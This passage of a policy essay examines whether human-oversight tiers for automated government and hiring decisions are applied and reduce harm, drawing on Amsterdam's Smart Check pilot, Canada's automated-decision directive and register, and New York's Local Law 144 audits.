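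*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early use of the AI targeting system Maven in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm. Civilian harm rose after the system was introduced, though the rise may have had other causes, such as a change in the number or type of strikes. The campaign therefore doesn't support the argument, made by supporters of AI targeting, that it protects civilians by making strikes more accurate.

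### Amsterdam's pilot and the missing cell

Amsterdam, by contrast, found the problems in a test and stopped. Its system, Smart Check, scored welfare applications and flagged those that an investigator should examine for possible errors or fraud. People would still decide what happened to each applicant. A 2025 investigation by Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* describes how the city developed the system.

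The city knew about the childcare scandal and took many of the precautions that experts recommend. It chose a model whose workings people could inspect, left out nationality and gender, consulted outside experts and tested for bias. The first version wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than others. The developers adjusted the training data, and the difference largely disappeared in testing.

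In 2023, the city tried the model on real applications for three months. The model was biased again, but this time it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also did no better than the existing process at finding applications that needed investigation, and the city dropped it. A council representing welfare recipients had opposed the project from early on, partly because it objected to treating applicants as suspects at all, and better accuracy would not have resolved that objection.

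A severity–likelihood matrix would have had trouble producing this result, because its cells differ only in the level of human involvement and all assume that the organisation will use the system. Bad results in the pilot would raise the likelihood rating and lead to HITL, which is the highest level of oversight in the matrix and which Smart Check already had.

Some of the frameworks allow an organisation to reject a system for reasons outside the matrix. Australia's pilot assessment let an agency drop a project, and the European Data Protection Supervisor advises against deploying a system that needs frequent correction. Green argues that a government shouldn't use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, "even with human oversight". But an organisation that starts with the matrix has usually already decided to deploy something.

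The earlier cost example compared only ways of using the software. With a reviewer who catches half of the errors, the cheapest tier was HOTL with an alarm, at $66.75 a case. If caseworkers without the software cost $60 a case, counting their time and mistakes, the agency should keep the caseworkers. It can find this out only by also measuring the existing process, as Amsterdam did.

Before using the matrix, an agency should establish whether the law allows the decision rule, whether the system does better than what it would replace, and whether people can get a wrong decision corrected before it hurts them. Robodebt would have failed on the law and MiDAS on its error rate, so neither would have reached the choice of oversight tier. It also helps to write down in advance which results would end the project, because once an agency has spent several years and a large budget on a model, almost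 any result can look like a reason to adjust it again.

Refusing to deploy a model also has drawbacks. After Amsterdam dropped its model, caseworkers went on choosing whom to investigate, with whatever biases they already had. A city that rejects software should apply the same tests to the people who do the work instead.

### The limits of learning from failures

These programmes are well documented because they went badly wrong, which makes them a poor guide to how often each tier of oversight fails. Suppose a country has 900 automated programmes without a human reviewer and 100 with one, and that two of the first group and one of the second become scandals. The inquiries would cover twice as many failures without a reviewer, but the failure rate would be about 0.2% without one and 1% with one. Nobody has a reliable count of the programmes that ran without scandal, so the real failure rate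 could be higher with a reviewer or without one.

Inquiries also work backwards from a known disaster. The 2014 legal advice and Palmen's memo stand out now because they were right, but officials at the time may have received many warnings, some about problems that never happened. That doesn't excuse ignoring 29 tribunal decisions, but the fact that an agency was warned is weaker evidence than it seems unless the warning was specific and somebody could have checked it. The Robodebt pilot meets those conditions better than most warnings because it gave the department its own data about the scheme.

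These cases are better at disproving general claims about oversight than at supporting them. One programme that harmed tens of thousands of people with officials in the loop is enough to disprove the claim that HITL is sufficient for severe decisions. Showing that HITL usually helps would require comparing similar programmes with and without it, chosen before their outcomes were known. MiDAS comes closest, with two groups of cases inside one agency, but nobody recorded what the staff had done.

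## Whether organisations apply the tiers as written

Suppose Dana's agency assesses its debt software, learns that a person must make each final decision, and hires a caseworker who approves every debt in ten seconds. The agency has completed the assessment and, on paper, follows the tier, but claimants receive almost as many false debts as before. Completing an assessment, following the resulting tier and reducing harm each need separate evidence.

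Most of the public evidence is about completing the assessment. The best source is Canada, where federal departments must publish theirs.

### How many systems Canadian departments have assessed

Departments were slow to submit assessments at first. The *Globe and Mail* found only one in an early count, submitted by the Treasury Board itself, according to Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*. By about 2022 there were five, according to *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review* by Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, the officials who look after the directive. The World Privacy Forum counted 22 in August 2024, nearly half of them from the immigration department, IRCC.

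Bitar and colleagues gave some innocent reasons for the low early count. The directive exempted older systems, and the pandemic took up much of the departments' time. But they also thought many departments might not know the directive existed or which systems it covered.

Whether 22 is still low depends on how many systems needed an assessment. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 systems on the first federal AI register, which the government released in November 2025. Dividing 22 by 409 doesn't give a compliance rate, because the register came out 15 months after the count and includes translation software and coding assistants, which don't usually support decisions about anyone's rights. Also, 44% of the systems were still in development, and a department has until launch to publish an assessment.

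Das and colleagues cite another study that found public government assessments for only about 12 of 303 automated tools (4%). This figure has a similar problem, since the directive doesn't cover every automated tool. Das and colleagues also found few completed assessments among the systems on the register, and conclude that there is a persistent gap between the formal rules and what the public can see. That seems right, but nobody can tell how large the gap is without a list of the systems the directive covers.

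Algorithmic impact assessments can be done in large numbers. Ashar, Ginena and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale*, describe 107 that they carried out with staff at one large company, mostly on systems that personalise or recommend content.

### The impact levels of published assessments

A Canadian department must have a person make the final decision only at Level III or IV. IRCC gave the levels of its first seven published assessments in a reply to a member of parliament, IRCC's *CIMM* (2023). The table adds the unemployment insurance model that closes recalculations with no predicted change:

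| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRCC's seven systems | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Unemployment insurance model | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1** | **7** | **0** | **0** |

None of the eight assessments reached Level III, the level that requires a human decision. They are a poor sample of the whole government, because seven come from one department. Other published assessments cover a Transport Canada program that looks for air cargo that might contain explosives, and a police tool that sorts images of child sexual exploitation. Systems like those would be a better test of whether severe uses reach Level III.

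Still, IRCC's results are surprising. Its seven systems include tools that help process applications from the spouses of people in Canada and from privately sponsored refugees. Level II is for moderate effects, but a wrong refusal could separate a couple or leave a refugee in danger. IRCC might reasonably answer that its tools don't refuse anyone, but the directive doesn't prohibit automated refusals at Level II, so IRCC could remove officers from many decisions and still comply.

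IRCC's seven Level II ratings could reflect accurate answers, generous answers or a questionnaire that gives severity too little weight, so they don't show that IRCC rated its systems dishonestly. The 62nd mitigation point can move a system from Level III to Level II, so an outsider with all the published scores could look for a sign of manipulation: an unusual number of systems with 62 or 63 points and very few with 60 or 61. Departments that worked hard to add real safeguards would produce the same pattern, so someone would then have to check that the safeguards exist.

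IRCC also reported that three of the seven systems don't use AI. One of those three can give final approval to some applications for emergency travel from Ukraine, making it one of the department's most automated systems. A rule or register that covers only AI could therefore miss decisions a computer makes without an officer. Canada's directive avoids this problem because it isn't limited to AI.

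### What the federal register omits about human discretion

About 86% of the systems on Canada's register are for government staff, so a person is at least present when most of them produce an output. Das and colleagues found that the entries describe what the software can do much more than how staff use it. Typical entries list the system's purpose, users, supplier and data sources. Few describe how staff learn to interpret an output or recognise a failure.

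The Canada Border Services Agency, for example, uses Fuzzy Search to flag high-risk travellers and goods. The system draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other on the register. Das and colleagues could not tell from its entry whether a flag is advice, an automatic trigger for screening or an informal cue. If an officer decides whether to act on the flag, the decision to search is human-in-the-loop. If every flag leads to a search, the software in effect determines who is searched, even though an officer carries out the search.

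Many entries also leave out the likelihood of error. Some describe their systems as pilots or experiments, which at least gives readers some warning. Others describe them as accurate or fast without mentioning limits. The entry for a system that verifies identity documents, for example, describes it as working "when certain criteria are met", which is too vague for an assessor to rate the likelihood of error.

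Some of these omissions probably come from how the government built the register. It called the register an early version and assembled it from existing material, including impact assessments, access-to-information requests and answers to parliamentary questions. These documents were unlikely to describe an officer's daily work. The register may also omit whole systems. Das and colleagues found no entry named Chinook, a tool that IRCC uses to process visa applications and that lawyers and researchers have criticised for years. The government may have excluded it or listed it under another name.

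Published documents can still be useful to the people affected. The immigration lawyer William Tao told World Privacy Forum that he was surprised to find an analysis of gender and age effects alongside one IRCC assessment. The analysis helped lawyers learn that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affect how a tool sorts applicants. A lawyer could use that to prepare a better application, but would not know how long the officer spends on the file.

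Das and colleagues studied the register rather than the offices that use the systems, so their findings don't show that officers are rubber-stamping. The officers who handle Fuzzy Search flags may check them carefully. The public has no way to know, and a department would need other records to prove it follows its tier.

### Who checks whether departments comply

In its 2023 reply, IRCC stated that nobody had found the department or any employee in breach of the directive, and that it had a perfect score on the directive in a government-wide review of management. It had also published more assessments than any other department. This is decent evidence that IRCC does its paperwork but weak evidence about the officers' work, since a department may have no recorded breaches only because no one looked for them.

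Enforcement has been light. The government can respond to a breach with anything from extra training to financial penalties for individuals, but Bitar and colleagues reported that Treasury Board officials had never taken disciplinary action over the directive. Departments also didn't have to work with those officials on their assessments. The early rules set no deadline for publishing assessments, so a department could release one long after the system was in use.

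The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed closer monitoring. A senior official in each department would sign a report confirming compliance before a system launches, and the Secretariat would publish a yearly summary. Departments would also record when people override a system and use those records to find and fix problems.

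A signature gives one official a personal reason to ask questions, but the department would still be judging itself. The report would also be written before launch, when caseworkers have not yet approved anything. To find out whether a department follows its tier, an outside auditor could pick a hundred finished cases at random and check who acted before each decision took effect, which documents they opened and how long they took.

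Summaries of the rules can also omit requirements. *SCITUS* (2026), a framework meant to help organisations comply with Canadian rules, lists peer review, detailed documentation, explanations and bias testing as the requirements at Level III, but not a final decision by a human. A team that worked only from this summary could meet every listed requirement and still let the software decide. *SCITUS* also gives 24 June 2026 as the deadline for existing systems to comply, so the earlier counts may understate how many departments comply now.

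### Avoiding a rule by adding or describing a human role

As Green argues, an agency can satisfy a ban on fully automated decisions by having someone sign off on them, and this costs the agency least when that person barely looks at each decision. In Dana's agency, a clerk who spent ten seconds on each debt would finish the month's 2,000 debts in less than six hours, while proper checks would take 333 hours.

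An agency may be able to avoid the assessment without adding a clerk if it describes its software differently. Canada's directive originally covered systems used to "recommend or make" a decision. According to Bitar and colleagues, some readers concluded that a system with a smaller role than recommending was exempt. The officials had meant to include anything that could influence a decision, even software that only reads text in a client's documents, and they suggested replacing "recommend" with "support". Under that wording, an agency that adds a clerk would still have to do the assessment. But the clerk could be enough to satisfy the Level III requirement, because someone who clicks "approve" has technically made the final decision.

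New York City's law on hiring software leaves employers to judge for themselves how much human judgment matters in their hiring decisions. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated tools to have them audited for race and gender bias every year, publish the results and notify applicants. The city's rules cover a tool if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

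An employer could give the software's score 40% of the weight, an interview 40% and references 20%. The score doesn't outweigh the interview, so the employer could conclude that the law doesn't apply. If the employer moved one percentage point from the interview to the score, applicants would hardly notice the difference, but the employer would need an audit.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and co-workers had 155 students look for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5%, and notices to applicants from 13. An employer with no audit report might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or might be breaking the law. Outsiders can't tell which, a situation Wright and co-workers call "null compliance", so the figures don't show that 95% of the employers broke the law.

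The same discretion makes the published audits hard to interpret. Auditors calculate an impact ratio by dividing one group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. Under a common rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination, and nearly all the published ratios were above that. The tools may be that fair, or employers with worse results may have decided they didn't have to publish.

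The New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. Part of the low compliance that Wright and co-workers saw may therefore have been real, and a more thorough regulator can find much more of it.

Local Law 144 requires audits and notices, not a human decision, so it doesn't directly test an oversight tier. But it suggests that regulators shouldn't rely on an employer's account of the human role. They could compare the stated weights with what happens to applicants. If the employer in the example interviews only people who score above 70, the score alone decides the outcome for everyone else, whatever weight the employer says it gives the interview.

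### What evidence would justify moving from HITL to HOTL

An organisation may start with a person approving each decision and plan to switch to supervision once it trusts the system. Many of Anthropic's users made this change with their coding agents as they gained experience. The plan is sensible if the trust comes from evidence, but Green and Chen's volunteers could not tell how accurate a risk score was even after using it 25 times.

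A long run of approvals is less reassuring than it looks. Suppose caseworkers approve 300 debts in a row without finding a mistake. How high the software's error rate could still be depends on how many errors they catch:

| Share of errors the caseworkers catch | Error rate that would still give a 5% chance of finding none in 300 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 20% | 5% |

In Dana's agency, 5% of debts are false. Caseworkers who catch a fifth of those errors would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of such a run of approvals, and caseworkers who catch none would always have one. An office that checks less carefully will therefore feel ready to stop checking sooner, so the approvals are little evidence that the debts are correct until someone independent has rechecked a sample.

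The agency also can't tell from the approvals how well the new arrangement would work. Under HOTL, a supervisor would depend on an alarm to find doubtful debts. The agency could test the alarm by running it in the background while caseworkers still approve every case. If independent staff rechecked 500 debts and found 25 false ones, the agency could count how many of the 25 the alarm had flagged. If the alarm had flagged about 70% of them, its true detection rate could still plausibly be anywhere from roughly 50% to 85%, so a cautious agency would want a larger sample.

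Good test results should count only for the software, the kind of case and the staff that the agency tested. A new version of the software may make different mistakes, and a change in employers' payroll systems could make the old version less accurate. It would help if the agency wrote down in advance which events would return it to HITL, such as a supplier's update or a recheck that finds more than a set number of false debts.

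More experience can lower the estimate of how likely an error is, but it doesn't make the error less severe. So even a thousand correct matches in the death register would not justify removing the delay before payments stop.

### Measuring whether harm fell

None of the Canadian or New York research described here compares the harm people suffered before and after an oversight tier took effect. The figures from Allegheny County and Kentucky compare outcomes before and after officials began using a risk score, but officials made the decisions in both periods. Michigan offers a closer comparison because its unemployment agency stopped deciding fraud cases by computer alone in August 2015. Rechecking random samples of cases from before and after that date would show how the error rate changed, although the agency may have fixed other faults at the same time.

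Canadian departments must publish information on how effectively and efficiently their systems meet a programme's objectives. That might eventually help, but more than five years after the directive took effect, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making* page still listed guidance on this duty as "upcoming". If a programme's objective is to clear a backlog, a department could also report success because its system is fast, even if the system makes more mistakes.

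Counts of complaints or appeals can be misleading. Suppose Dana's agency issues 100 false debts a month with confusing letters, and 10% of the people affected appeal. It then hires caseworkers, who cut false debts to 50 a month, and rewrites the letters so clearly that 40% appeal. Appeals rise from 10 to 20 a month even though false debts have halved.

An agency about to introduce a tier could collect much better evidence at little extra cost. Few agencies can train all their caseworkers at once, so Dana's could choose at random which half of its offices start HITL in January and which start in July. In the spring, independent staff would recheck 1,000 of the software's proposed debts from each half. If 5% of proposed debts are false and caseworkers catch half of them, the staff would find about 50 false debts still standing in the offices yet to start and about 25 in the others. Chance would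 rarely produce a difference that large. The staff would also count the correct debts that caseworkers had wrongly cancelled, and follow up the false ones to learn how many people had missed a rent payment or lost a home.
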